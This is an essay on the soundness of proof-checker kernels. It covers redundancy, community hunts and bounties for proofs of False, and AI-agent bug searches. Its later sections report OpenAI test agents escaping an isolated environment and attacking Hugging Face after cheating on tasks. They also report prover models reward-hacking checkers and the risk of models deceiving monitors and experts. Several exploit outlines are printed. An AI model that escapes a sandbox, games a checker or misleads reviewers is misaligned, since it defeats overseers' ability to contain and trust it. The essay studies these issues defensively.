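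Most of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings rather than slips. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail with limited precision. About half of all faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

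Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They said the student programmers had followed a "casual programming process" with inadequate testing, on a problem too small to allow much diversity. They also said that their own experiment at UCLA had produced different results, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

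In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and data structures, so it left less room for diversity than their own experiment did.

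Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger case, mainly because others confirmed their result. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs from four universities, developed with a method close to UCLA's. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

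Mark Joseph objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs make *similar* errors. This was reasonable for missile software, because a launch program has 241 outputs, so two programs that fail on the same input may produce different results, which exposes the failure. The objection does not help proof checkers, because they have only two verdicts and two wrong acceptances always look the same.

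Redundancy is still useful. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on 0.07% of the inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on roughly 0.0001%.

The arena shows a similar pattern. Its entries accepted invalid proofs 29 times in total, 22 of them on the same seven tests. Six entries accepted the same proof, which tests recursor rules for nested types. Three of the six, nanoclo (written in Rust), vow-lean-kernel (Vow) and lazylean (C++), accepted only two, two and three invalid proofs overall. If their mistakes had fallen at random among the 97 tests, the chance of all three sharing one would have been about 1 in 800. This comparison is rough, because the three may share code and the arena includes tests that had already exposed mistakes. But Ramana Kumar's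 bug in the official kernel also involved nested types, so they do seem to be one of the hard parts of writing a checker.

### What a second checker is worth against chance

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts a given invalid proof with probability 0.01, and a user believes a proof only if both accept it. If the checkers fail independently, both accept the invalid proof with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

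Now suppose that 10% of each checker's failures have a common cause, such as an ambiguity in the format or a misunderstanding that both authors share. These failures affect both checkers at once, with probability 0.001. The other failures have probability 0.009 in each checker and coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The probability that both checkers fail is therefore about 0.0011, which is 11 times the figure for independent checkers.

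| Checkers that must all accept | Independent failures | 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

The second checker still helps a lot. A third adds almost nothing if the common cause affects it too, so replacing a checker with a less similar one would be better than adding more of the same kind. Each extra checker also causes more valid proofs to be rejected, as happened with lean4lean and the fluid equations.

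The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share for Lean's kernels. Measuring it would be difficult. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. Shared failures of such programs are so rare that seeing enough of them would take an impractical number of test runs.

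### What it is worth against an attacker

These probabilities apply to proofs that go wrong by accident, not to proofs written by an attacker. The kernels are public, so an attacker can study the code, try millions of inputs in private and submit only the one that works. A checker that fails on one input in a trillion works well for honest users, but it offers little protection against someone who can find that input.

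Security against an attacker depends on whether each checker has any exploitable bug. Suppose each of two checkers independently has one with probability 0.5. Then both have one with probability 0.25, so adding the second checker only halves the risk. A third such checker would reduce it to 0.125. The improvement is smaller if the checkers tend to have the same bugs. For example, if a bug in one raises the probability of a bug in the other to 0.8, both have one with probability 0.4.

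To fool two checkers with different bugs, an attacker needs a single proof in which every step gets past both, even if they accept it for different reasons. Putting two separate exploits in one file would fail because each checker would reject the exploit written for the other. Some pairs of bugs may be impossible to combine, but this obstacle is not dependable, since Kumar combined unrelated bugs in the official kernel and nanoda in July 2026. When two checkers share a bug, as these two did in August, one ordinary exploit can be enough.

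## Community searches for a proof of False

Several communities have invited their members to prove False. In others, people post suspicious proofs on a forum or issue tracker for experts to examine, but there is no organised hunt.

### A contest in Munich

Haslbeck and Wimmer (2019), in *Competitive Proving for Fun*, describe a system they built at the Technical University of Munich for online theorem-proving contests. The organisers write a definitions file and a check file, and Isabelle loads the contestant's submission between the two. The check file restates the goal and cites the contestant's theorem as its proof. If Isabelle reports no error, the contestant scores, so the contest needs no human judge.

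The first contestants were colleagues from the university's Isabelle group, all expert users. They solved the contest problems within minutes and also found several ways to make the system accept False. Haslbeck and Wimmer describe three of these but give no total.

The simplest approach was to define a new constant named False and make it equal to True. Isabelle can distinguish this constant from the original False, but it read the check file after the submission, so "False" in the goal meant the new one.

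Another trick used a flaw that Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu had described in 2015. Isabelle's definitions could run in a circle by way of a type:

```
c is a truth value with no definition yet
T is the type whose values are True and c
c means "T has at least two different values"
```

If c is true, then T has only one value, so c is false. If c is false, then T has two values, so c is true. Isabelle had a check for such circular definitions, but a contestant could switch it off.

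The last trick was to configure Isabelle's code generator to translate False as True, then use a proof method that runs the generated code and accepts the result unchecked, much as `native_decide` does in Lean.

In all three cases, the contestants exploited the judging system, not a bug in Isabelle's kernel. Their results are useful to anyone who plans to rely on that system. Haslbeck and Wimmer changed it to save the list of known constants and types before loading the submission, and to read the goal using that list, so that False keeps its original meaning. They also banned the keywords that the other two tricks used.

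Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's main developers, commented on a draft of the paper. He did not believe that Isabelle could ever run unattended as a checker and resist abuse, because its developers had assumed for decades that users meant well. He wrote that this would take a different proof checker, "but I don't know a suitable system".

In October 2018, Proving for Fun, the public version of the contest, set the task *Break the System* (2018), which invites anyone to fool the contest system or their favourite proof assistant. The organisers wrote versions for Isabelle and Coq, and later for Lean 3.4.2. There is also an ACL2 version, which asks for a proof that the first element of any list is `nil`. The contest rules forbid unproved gaps and extra axioms, and the proof must check in under ten seconds, which excludes exploits that need a long computation. The monthly contest closed at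 the end of October 2018, but another contest with all the site's tasks runs until 2028. Neither the task's page nor Haslbeck and Wimmer's paper gives the number of successful submissions.

### Suspected breaks on the forums

The Lean forum has no contest rules. Someone posts a file, other people run it, and whoever can explain the result in effect judges it.

Kurkiewicz (2024) posted a file in *not a soundness issue* that proved 2n is divisible by 3 for every n and used this to derive False. His own installation accepted the file, but the web version of Lean did not. Within 23 minutes, Kyle Miller had listed the proof's axioms and found `sorry` among them. A tactic had inserted it without any warning, so the fault was in the tactic, not the kernel. Updating Mathlib and Lean made the false proof fail, and Miller suggested which recent fix was responsible.

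Other posts describe real breaks. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, used `Lean.reduceBool`, which makes the kernel run compiled code while it checks a proof. In outline:

```
def coin := (true if a random byte is at least 128, otherwise false)
theorem first  : reduceBool coin = false   -- proved by running coin
theorem second : reduceBool coin = true    -- proved by running coin again
```

The kernel draws a new random byte for each theorem. If the first draw gives false and the second gives true, the kernel accepts both theorems, which together prove that false equals true. This happens a quarter of the time, and the proof's list of axioms is empty. Carneiro suggested making `reduceBool` an axiom so that it would appear in the list. Somebody who tried the file only once would probably have dismissed the report, so reports of soundness bugs should include how often the proof succeeds.

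The forum has no count of accepted breaks, and people sometimes have to ask what the community already knows. In *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, Rute (2025) listed three known methods and asked for others. Bhavik Mehta supplied an entry from Lean's issue tracker that partly combined two of them.

Rocq's list of critical bugs is a better record than forum threads, but it mixes bugs people hunted for with bugs they found by accident, so it does not measure how productive the hunting was.

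### Agda's label for inconsistencies

Agda's issue tracker uses the label `false` for proofs of the empty type that Agda accepts without any option known to be unsafe, such as `--type-in-type`, which lets a universe contain itself. Anyone can file an issue, and the maintainers decide whether it gets the label. Whether a proof qualifies depends on which options the developers call unsafe. If they reclassify an option as unsafe, a proof of False that needs it no longer qualifies, even though the code is the same.

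Some reports start on the mailing list. In 2009 Dan Doel got Agda to accept that every function is injective, meaning that it never sends two inputs to the same output. A function that sends both true and false to 0 would then be injective, which gives true = false. Sicard-Ramírez (2009) replied in *Proof of False* with a link to the issue and said that the developers had fixed the bug three hours earlier.

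In October 2020 Vlad Rusu posted a proof of False that used a slightly wrong definition of the natural numbers with sized types. Bärenz (2020), in *slightly wrong sized datatype definition leads to proof of False*, listed three earlier issues about sized types but could not tell whether the new proof exploited the same fault as any of them. He suggested filing another issue. The number of issues with the label is therefore not a reliable count of distinct faults, which would require tracing each proof to its cause.

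Issue numbers make the history easier to follow. For example, Agda's 2.6.4 release notes link the fix for an inconsistency in the treatment of large indices to issue 6654.

### A drink for a hole in the mini kernel

On 25 February 2026 Breitner offered to buy a drink at the next Lean event for anyone who found a soundness bug in his mini kernel. He had written this small checker from scratch for the Lean Kernel Arena. It supports only part of Lean, and he wrote that it should be sound for that part but probably wasn't. He named one gap he already knew of, a missing check for duplicate declarations, and pointed to design choices he considered risky. The offer was open to everyone on the Lean forum, with Breitner as the judge.

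Nobody relies on the mini kernel, so a soundness bug in it does no harm. But Breitner reasoned that finding one would reveal a missing test, and that adding the test would help every other checker in the arena. Writing the arena's tests had already exposed faults in nanoda and lean4lean.

No claim appeared in the forum thread by the end of February. In late November, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "mini"* page showed that the mini kernel had rejected 76 of the 97 invalid proofs, declined the other 21 and accepted none. These results are little evidence of how hard anyone had tried to break the kernel, because its author could already use these tests to correct it.

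The arena also has a tutorial for newcomers, a sequence of small tests that starts with basic definitions and works up to recursors, projections and quotient types. The website shows each test as ordinary Lean code, but Snir Broshi, who was thinking of writing a checker, found the site unhelpful because it did not show the exported files that a checker has to read. These files are hard to read. According to Hanson, the export of one basic fact about addition takes 572 lines. Breitner thought that authors stop caring about the raw format once they have written a parser. Julian Berman, who was working on a Python checker, agreed but said that he and Aaron Hill had rewritten their parser four times. By late November their checker could process Mathlib in 96 seconds, but it accepted four invalid proofs in Lean Kernel Arena.

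### Metamath's few readers

Metamath is a proof system designed to be as simple as possible. Its verifiers mostly substitute strings of symbols into other strings, and they don't need a guard checker or universe levels. Even so, in a Hacker News thread started by RebelPotato, the user LegionMammal978 reported finding soundness bugs in "a couple major verifiers". LegionMammal978's explanation was that few people use Metamath and even fewer read the verifiers' code closely.

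*A curious bug in metamath-exe verification* (House, 2025) presents a 224-byte file that metamath-exe accepts as a proof of an arbitrary formula, assuming only that the formula is grammatical. Metamath's compressed proofs use letters to encode numbers that refer to earlier statements and steps. The last 27 letters of House's proof encode 2⁶⁴ − 49, which a signed 64-bit variable stores as −49. The program did not check for this overflow, and presumably looked up an entry from before the start of its table. When House printed the accepted proof, its last step cited the theorem it was supposed to prove.

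House had tested the exploit only on his own Linux machine, because it depends on the operating system. A Python verifier is immune because Python's integers do not overflow, and another verifier, metamath-knife, checks for the problem. A fourth, mmj2, lacks the check, but House thought the worst result there would be a disguised gap or a proof that ends early.

Newcomers have also found faults in metamath-exe. In November 2022, a new user reported several problems with the program in *Bugs in Metamath* (Gino, 2022), and Carneiro asked him to use the issue tracker, where they would be easier to follow. A few days later, *Strange behaviour of Metamath* (Gino, 2022) presented a tiny file with a wrong proof that the program's verification command had accepted, although its proof editor reported an error.

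By July 2025 Gino Giotto had found a subtler issue that a search for False would have missed. Suppose someone defines {x} as {y | y = x}. The name y is arbitrary, so Metamath lets a user expand the definition with y in one place and z in another. Both results equal {x}, so {y | y = x} = {z | z = x}. This proves, without the axioms that normally justify it, that renaming the variable is harmless. Giotto used the same effect to derive a restricted form of one of Metamath's axioms from others that are too weak to prove it on their own. The theorem is true in ordinary mathematics, so it causes no contradiction. Metamath's defenders can point out that it formally treats definitions as axioms, but Giotto's proof also passed in MM0, a related system that is supposed to prevent definitions from adding any strength.

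Maes (2025), in *Digest for metamath@googlegroups.com*, responded by asking for a log of earlier exploits, since people might one day use Metamath to check adversarial claims. Steven Nguyen knew of no such log, but he had a personal list of proofs of False. Two weeks later, House asked a similar question about past verifier bugs, and nobody answered in his thread.

### Keeping a useful record

Old exploits should be public and runnable, so that people can try them on other checkers. The propositional extensionality problem in Coq was found in Agda this way. Falso, a Coq package, provided a runnable exploit for a bug in `vm_compute`, one of Coq's fast conversion machines. A user could install it, import its proof of False and prove any lemma without Coq listing any assumptions. Its author wanted to maintain a proof of False for each version of Coq that had a known bug, but Falso was removed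 from Coq's package repository because of what the author calls "a political turmoil". The arena's test files are a less provocative way to keep the same information. Each of the August 2026 exploits has a file with an explanation and the versions that accepted it.

A hunt also needs predictable judging. Robinson's *Break the Formal Semantics* sets a good example, though its target is a mathematical description, in Lean, of the programming language Solidity. Contestants look for a program that behaves differently under the description and under the real compiler. An automatic harness runs both and compares the results. It separates programs the description can't handle from programs the description gets wrong, and a contestant's score is the number of *distinct* confirmed findings. For a proof checker, a harness can check whether a file proves False, but a person still has to decide whether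 two files exploit the same bug.

The biggest gap in the public record is failed searches. Kurkiewicz posted because he thought he had succeeded. Somebody who spends a weekend on the same kernel and finds nothing has no obvious reason to post, so people report few null results and almost never how many hours they spent searching. Even successes can be known only through hearsay. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter repeated an anecdote that the first parallel version of Isabelle's kernel allowed a proof of False. According to the anecdote, the kernel could accept a theorem on the promise of a later proof, and that proof could rely on the same promise.

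This makes it hard to compare checkers by their number of known bugs. LegionMammal978 distinguishes bugs that users come across by accident from bugs that someone has to find by studying the code. The number found by accident depends on which features people use, the number found by study depends on how many people read the source, and both depend on the number of users. Carneiro reported no soundness bugs in Lean 3's kernel, against dozens for Coq, but Coq has had longer to accumulate them, and nobody recorded how much effort went into attacking either. The Munich task was an open attack on Lean 3, so a count of failed submissions would have given some measure of that effort.

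Recording a failed search takes a few minutes. An entry, invented here, might look like this:

```
target:        checker X, version 2.3; exported proofs only
axioms:        the three standard ones
searched:      recursor rules for nested types
not searched:  universe levels, string literals
method:        read the source, then wrote 40 test files
effort:        11 hours, one person, has written a checker before
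result:        no wrong acceptance; 2 crashes; all files attached
```

Without the "not searched" line, a reader might take 11 hours spent on one feature as evidence about the whole kernel. The searcher's experience also matters, because an hour of searching by Hanson is stronger evidence than an hour by a beginner. The 40 failed files are still useful because a later version of the checker, or a different checker, may accept one of them.

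## Setting AI agents to search for kernel bugs

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. Given a kernel's source code, it can notice a missing check, write a file that exploits the gap, run the checker on it and revise the file if the checker rejects it. Human experts hunt for bugs in much the same way. An agent tries far fewer inputs than a fuzzer, but it has a reason for each one. It can also log everything it tries, which people rarely do.

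### Stérin's experiment

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used AI agents to search for proofs of False in Rocq and in three Lean kernels. Stérin founded the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration whose main theorem has a proof in Coq. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had different roles. Stérin gave them tips from experts and lists of past bugs. The search used about 72 hours of compute.

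| Target | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

The agents also found other bugs that they did not turn into proofs of False.

Security advisories later credited Stérin with two faults in Rocq's guard checker. In the first, a recursive function passes itself to a second recursive function, which then makes the illegal call. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* explains that Rocq rejected this when the second function was an ordinary definition, because the guard checker unfolded the definition and found the call. It did not follow the call through another recursive function. The second fault, described in VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint via Unchecked Cross Calls*, involves functions that call each other. Neither exploit needs an axiom, a plugin or an unsafe flag,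 and Rocq's report of assumptions shows nothing unusual. That makes them easier to use than many of the Lean exploits, which need a metaprogram.

The experts' tips for Rocq were more precise than those for Lean, so the agents had a better idea of where to look, and the table is not a fair ranking of the two. The agents found no bugs in Lean's official kernel, although it did have some in March. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the bug Ramana Kumar exploited in July affected every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0, which came out after the experiment.

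The agents did not find all of Rocq's soundness bugs either. Version 9.2.0 fixed both of the faults above but still accepted two other proofs of False. VulnCheck credits Yann Leray with one, which again exploits a fault in the guard checker. VulnCheck's *Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* credits the other to Gaëtan Gilbert, the Rocq developer who had earlier exploited the Set+2 error.

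In some cases the agents found a real bug but dismissed it, and experts later exploited it. The agents were better at noticing bugs than at judging what an attacker could do with them.

### Lean's official kernel, July to September

Patrick Hulin made the summer's first AI-assisted discovery of a bug in Lean's official kernel, using GPT-5.6 Sol. When the kernel checks the swap theorem, it replaces the assumption `h` with a free variable, a temporary name for an arbitrary proof of p ∧ q. A finished proof must contain no free variables, because a leftover one acts as an assumption that the theorem doesn't state. The kernel enforced this for definitions and theorems, but not for opaque declarations, whose values it hides from later proofs. It would therefore accept an opaque value containing a free variable from a metaprogram.

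So the kernel had the right check in two places but lacked it in a third. An agent can search for this pattern systematically by listing each check and looking for other places that need it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a similar change, which added more checks against free variables and closed another possible soundness hole.

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI audited Lean with a security-focused model. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) credits him with reporting three ways to prove False, found with OpenAI's internal models. Two were in the kernel, one in the cache whose results depended on earlier queries and the other in the check that treated a stuck computation as ordinary data. The third was the counter overflow in the runtime. All three require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check other people's proofs but hardly affect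 someone compiling their own.

An OpenAI agent then built two distinct exploits from the cache fault. Building them takes a different skill from spotting a suspicious line of code, because they need carefully engineered hash collisions. Nanoda caught both exploits, and so did lean-inductive-models, a new tool that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler ones for rechecking. The second exploit was useful to the developers because a patch aimed at the first might not have stopped it. They replaced the cache altogether and made the kernel type-check the recursors it generates.

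After Kumar's AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, wrote that AIs are very good at exploiting kernel bugs and that "this is going to keep happening", as Brossard reports.

No comparable published hunt appears to have covered Agda, Isabelle or HOL Light, so the lack of AI-found bugs in those systems is not evidence that they are sounder than Rocq or Lean.

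### A working procedure

These hunts suggest a procedure that a small team could follow.

1. **Seal the environment.** The agents get the source code, a way to build the checker and no network access. They are under instructions to break software, and may break the wrong software. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on exploitation tasks in an isolated environment. They got out through the service that supplied software packages, which had some access to the internet, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, add that most of the agents had already completed their tasks by cheating.
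2. **Give each agent one component,** such as universe levels, recursors or the parser for exported proofs. A few agents should take pairs of components, since many past inconsistencies came from two features that were harmless separately. The list should extend beyond the kernel. Selsam's third fault was in the runtime, and the string fault that Trail of Bits found with GPT-5.6 was in the library.
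3. **Supply the past bugs of that component,** with their causes, fixes and test files.
4. **Accept only a machine-checked proof of False as a success.** A separate judge should hold the statement and the list of allowed axioms, run a clean copy of the checker where the agents can't alter it, and repeat the run in case the result depends on chance.
5. **Keep everything short of False,** including crashes, missing checks and wrong acceptances that seem useless.
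6. **Have an expert review each verdict of "not exploitable".**
7. **Log the effort,** including the model, the prompts, the compute, the expert hours and the parts of the code that no agent examined.

In an LCF-style system such as HOL Light, the judge would look for a value of type `thm` that states False, with no added axioms. One agent should examine the programming language the system is written in.

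A brief for one agent might look like this:

```
component:    nested inductive types
target:       checker X, version 2.3; exported proofs only
past bugs:    1. arguments for unused type parameters escaped
                 type-checking
              2. user-chosen names clashed with names that the
                 kernel generates
questions:    does each fix close every route to the same fault?
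              which checks exist for ordinary types but not here?
success:      the judge accepts a file that proves False
also record:  wrong acceptances, crashes and missing checks,
              with your reasons if you think them harmless
```

The checker is invented, but both past bugs are from the Lean 4.33.0 release notes. An agent may also know of past bugs it wasn't given. Kumar's July exploit also needed a bug in nanoda, which someone else had reported and Bailey's project had fixed a week before the Lean bug came to light. According to de Moura's postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that his model had seen the report. A team that wants to measure how well a model finds *new* bugs should therefore record which reports were public before the search.

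Step 6 takes the most human time, but Stérin's results are the reason not to skip it. A single accepted file proves that a bug is exploitable, but failed attempts can't prove that it isn't, because that would require ruling out every file anyone could write. Kang and Kim prove more generally that any computable method that proposes attacks on a program and stops after a set number of tries will give up too soon on infinitely many breakable programs, however good its proposals are. They treat assurance as all or nothing, so their theorem doesn't make a failed search worthless as evidence about a particular kernel. But it does mean that an agent's failure to exploit a bug is a poor reason to stop investigating it.

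Language models can be good at sorting findings when the question is narrower. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had one review warnings from an automatic tool that looks for badly stated Lean theorems, such as those that divide by a number without ruling out zero. The model cut 427 warnings to 277 and kept every confirmed error. It only had to look for a safeguard in the surrounding code, whereas dismissing a kernel bug requires ruling out every way to exploit it.

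An easy intermediate step is to give each dismissed bug to a second agent whose only job is to exploit it. That agent should also see the other dismissed bugs, because two of them may be dangerous together, as with the list rules in BCF's checker. The expert can then start with the cases where the checker accepted something it should have rejected, which are usually closer to a proof of False than a missing check that nobody has managed to reach.

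### Yield and cost

Stérin's agents produced ten proofs of False in about 72 hours of compute, or about one every seven hours. The available figures for fuzzing come from different targets, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Search | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stérin's agents | Rocq and three Lean kernels | About 72 hours of compute, plus expert tips | 10 proofs of False, plus other bugs |
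| Cai and colleagues, fuzzing only | BCF's checker in Linux | 8 worker-hours, 64 million certificates | 5 of the 13 bugs, 2 of them found no other way |
| Gopinathan's fuzzers | A verified Lean program and Lean's runtime | About 300 fuzzer-hours, 106 million runs | 1 memory fault and 1 crash |

Fuzzing BCF's checker seems to find the most bugs per hour, but the comparison is misleading because that checker is small and new, while experts have been finding and fixing bugs in Rocq for decades. The fuzzing also relied on Keel, a second checker that Cai's team had to write before they could recognise most wrong acceptances. Stérin's agents didn't need a second checker, since a proof of False is enough to show that something is wrong.

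An hour of fuzzing also isn't equivalent to an hour of agent time, because a fuzzer runs on one ordinary processor core while an agent also makes calls to a large language model. The 72 hours don't include the time experts spent on tips beforehand and on dismissed bugs afterwards. The Lean Language Reference gives the results of Selsam's audit but not how much effort it took.

The two methods are also easy to combine. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how, in Gopinathan's test of the compression program, a Claude agent set up the 16 fuzzers and wrote 48 exploit files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in other zlib implementations. For a kernel, an agent could do the reading and write a generator for each suspicious rule, and the fuzzer could then try millions of variations that would be inefficient for the agent to try itself.

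### Bugs that models find during training

A model may also find a bug without anyone asking it to look. Companies train theorem-proving models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a theorem many times, a checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes outputs like the accepted ones more likely. If the checker accepts an attempt that exploits a bug, training reinforces the exploit just as it would a valid proof.

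Training may even favour exploits. One common method scores each attempt at a theorem by taking its reward, subtracting the average for the group of attempts, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 32 attempts succeed, each success scores 1. If only one succeeds, it scores about 5.6. Training therefore reinforces an exploit that works by luck on a theorem the model can't otherwise prove much more strongly than a routine proof. If the theorem is false, only an exploit can earn a reward.

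The best-documented cases involve weak checks around the kernel. One is DeepSeek-Prover-V2's `apply?` trick. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that the small version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, learned it, so this kind of cheating doesn't require a frontier model. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes another case, in a prover from the Chinese company Meituan. The training check confirmed that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem's definition matched the original, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. The model learned to cheat by adding its own commands and helper definitions. Its developers wrote a parser that inspects each proof for such additions and resumed training from step 80, after which the cheating largely stopped. The model still gets a reward for any trick that the parser can't recognise.

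No public account appears to show a model discovering a *kernel* bug in this way. Kumar's exploit is not an example, because he used the bug knowingly. But the usual training setup would make such a discovery easier for a model than for an attacker who has to get past comparator. To check many proofs quickly, developers use programs like Kimina Lean Server, which compiles submissions in a pool of long-running Lean processes. *Reward-Oracle MCTS* took all its rewards from this server, although its subtitle calls for auditing proofs at the kernel level. If a model may submit arbitrary Lean code to such a server, it can run metaprograms in the kernel's process. It could then have exploited Hulin's bug, which is harmless to users of comparator.

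It is also hard to know what a model was doing when it found an exploit. Rute (2025) pointed out that nobody outside DeepSeek had seen the model's reasoning for the `apply?` proofs. The model might have treated the trick as a legitimate step.

It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them or whether some turned up when a model gamed its reward, as Max, a formal-methods researcher, writes in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 attribute the discovery of the three fixed in that version to adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search, but they don't describe what prompted the testing.

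Max has bet his co-author Thomas, a Lean metaprogrammer, $256 that an AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. To win, he needs a flawed proof that passes comparator, gets attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers and survives at least 48 hours. The flaw can be in the statement or in Lean. Max and Thomas both worry that a model trained to get past the kernel and a company's monitoring would also be good at deceiving people.

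Thomas expects models to cheat and to find more soundness bugs, but he thinks the exploits will be brittle. For example, if you write the malformed data type from the Collatz exploit back out as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the type reaches the kernel. A company could run this test automatically on every proof that earns a reward. It would catch exploits that depend on bypassing the front end, but it would miss any Lean exploit written as ordinary source code, as Stérin's Rocq exploits were.

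Another safeguard is to plant false statements among the training problems, so that any accepted proof of one reveals a fault. Rute noted, however, that a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false but may cheat on a statement that is less obviously false. A company could get around this by asking the model to prove an open or difficult statement and, in a separate attempt, its negation. If the checker accepts both proofs, they combine into a proof of False, provided that neither relies on an altered definition or an added axiom. The company could also search the accepted proofs from past training runs for such pairs.

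## Designing a bounty for proofs of False

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who find faults in a program. Most bounties need staff to decide whether each reported fault is real. For a proof checker, the organiser can rerun the checker on the submitted file to see whether it accepts a proof of False.

Prizes for flaws in ordinary mathematics are much harder to judge. Scientific American's *$1 Million Will Go to the Mathematician Who Busts the ‘ABC Conjecture’* describes a prize for finding a flaw in Shinichi Mochizuki's disputed proof, which uses some 500 pages of new formalism. Judges have to understand that formalism to tell whether an alleged flaw is real. Disputes over a proof of False are about scope, meaning whether the file broke the right program under the right conditions.

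Comparator's configuration already settles part of the scope. A trusted file would state `theorem prize : False`, and the settings, in the format that Lean documents, would be:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["prize"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The organiser would add the version of each program and limits on time and memory.

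### What people have tried

No proof kernel appears to have a standing cash bounty. For Lean, the nearest things are Breitner's offer of a drink for a hole in his mini kernel and a $256 wager about undetected false proofs.

Coq briefly had one. Hirai (2017), in *Blockchains*, tells the story of Proof Market, a website where people offered bitcoins for Coq proofs. Yoichi Hirai, who ran it, put 0.999 bitcoin on False, and in January 2014 somebody claimed it with this:

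```
Inductive False := I.

Theorem inhabitant : False.
Proof.
exact I.
Qed.
```

The first line defines a new type called False that has a value, the same trick that later worked in Munich. The site banned certain words in submissions, such as "Load" and "Declare", but a ban on `Inductive` would have ruled out many honest proofs. Hirai paid, and later closed the site. The winner wrote to Hirai that he still hoped to prove Coq itself inconsistent, so the winner did not think he had done so yet. Hirai's slides show only one break, but Kevin Buzzard remembers more than one. In *Is there a bounty system?*, a thread started by Khoriaty (2024), Buzzard says that each proof of False was enough to claim all the site's bounties at once, until the organisers gave up.

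The idea returned in *blockchain theorem bounties*, where Fomin (2024) announced a system that paid play money for Lean proofs. His first checker pasted the proof under the theorem, ran Lean, and looked for errors and `sorry`. Kim Morrison asked him to post a bounty for False so people could start pointing out the checker's vulnerabilities, and he did so within 20 minutes. Geoffrey Irving asked whether every bounty was already a bounty for False, since a proof of False would collect them all. Bolton Bailey collected an ordinary bounty the same day. Nobody in the thread reported collecting the one for False over the next two weeks, but they had little reason to try because the reward was play money.

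Mario Carneiro advised against putting much money into such a system, because people would claim all of it several times. He said Lean was not designed for security and recommended a simpler system such as Metamath or HOL Light. Morrison worried that people would mistake a break of Fomin's checker for a break of Lean. Comparator has since addressed part of Carneiro's objection, although Kumar's bug got past it in July 2026.

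A contest run by the investment firm Paradigm shows that people will hunt for this kind of bug without pay. Its target is the Lean description of Solidity mentioned earlier, and each confirmed finding earns one point. By October 2026, the ten leading contestants listed by Robinson had 252 confirmed findings from 944 attempts. The top four had 188 of those findings. A new description of a whole programming language probably has far more bugs than a mature kernel, and some of the findings are valid programs that the description failed to handle. Even so, the contest has found and fixed many bugs for very little money.

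In 2026, a competitor called QED Audit used a loophole to take over the leaderboard of *zk.golf*, a contest run by the security firm zkSecurity. Contestants design circuits, which are systems of equations used in zero-knowledge proofs. The most efficient circuit wins if it comes with a Lean proof that it meets the specification, and comparator checks the proof. zkSecurity had announced that AI models could be trusted with this work because they "cannot fool the theorem prover". The news item *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits* gives only a tentative account of the loophole. It says that the specification had the form "if p, then q" and that QED Audit apparently made p false, which makes the implication true whatever the circuit does.

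If that account is right, Lean gave the correct result for a bad specification. zkSecurity had already closed a similar loophole by requiring contestants to also prove that their circuit accepts correct results. Without that requirement, they could have submitted a circuit whose equations have no solution. Such a circuit is sound because it never certifies a wrong result, and it can be very small, but it is useless. A bounty on False avoids this class of loophole because False has no premise that a contestant could make false.

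### Scope, duplicates and partial findings

The rules should specify what the attacker controls. For example, leanprover, the organisation that hosts Lean's code, has a security policy for submitted proofs under which the attacker controls the submission file and its folder. The trusted statement, the settings and the Lean version come from a clean copy on every run. A bounty could use almost the same wording, with the latest stable release as the target, and exclude bugs already reported publicly. It should also exclude anyone who wrote or reviewed the relevant kernel code, since they could plant a bug and then claim the prize.

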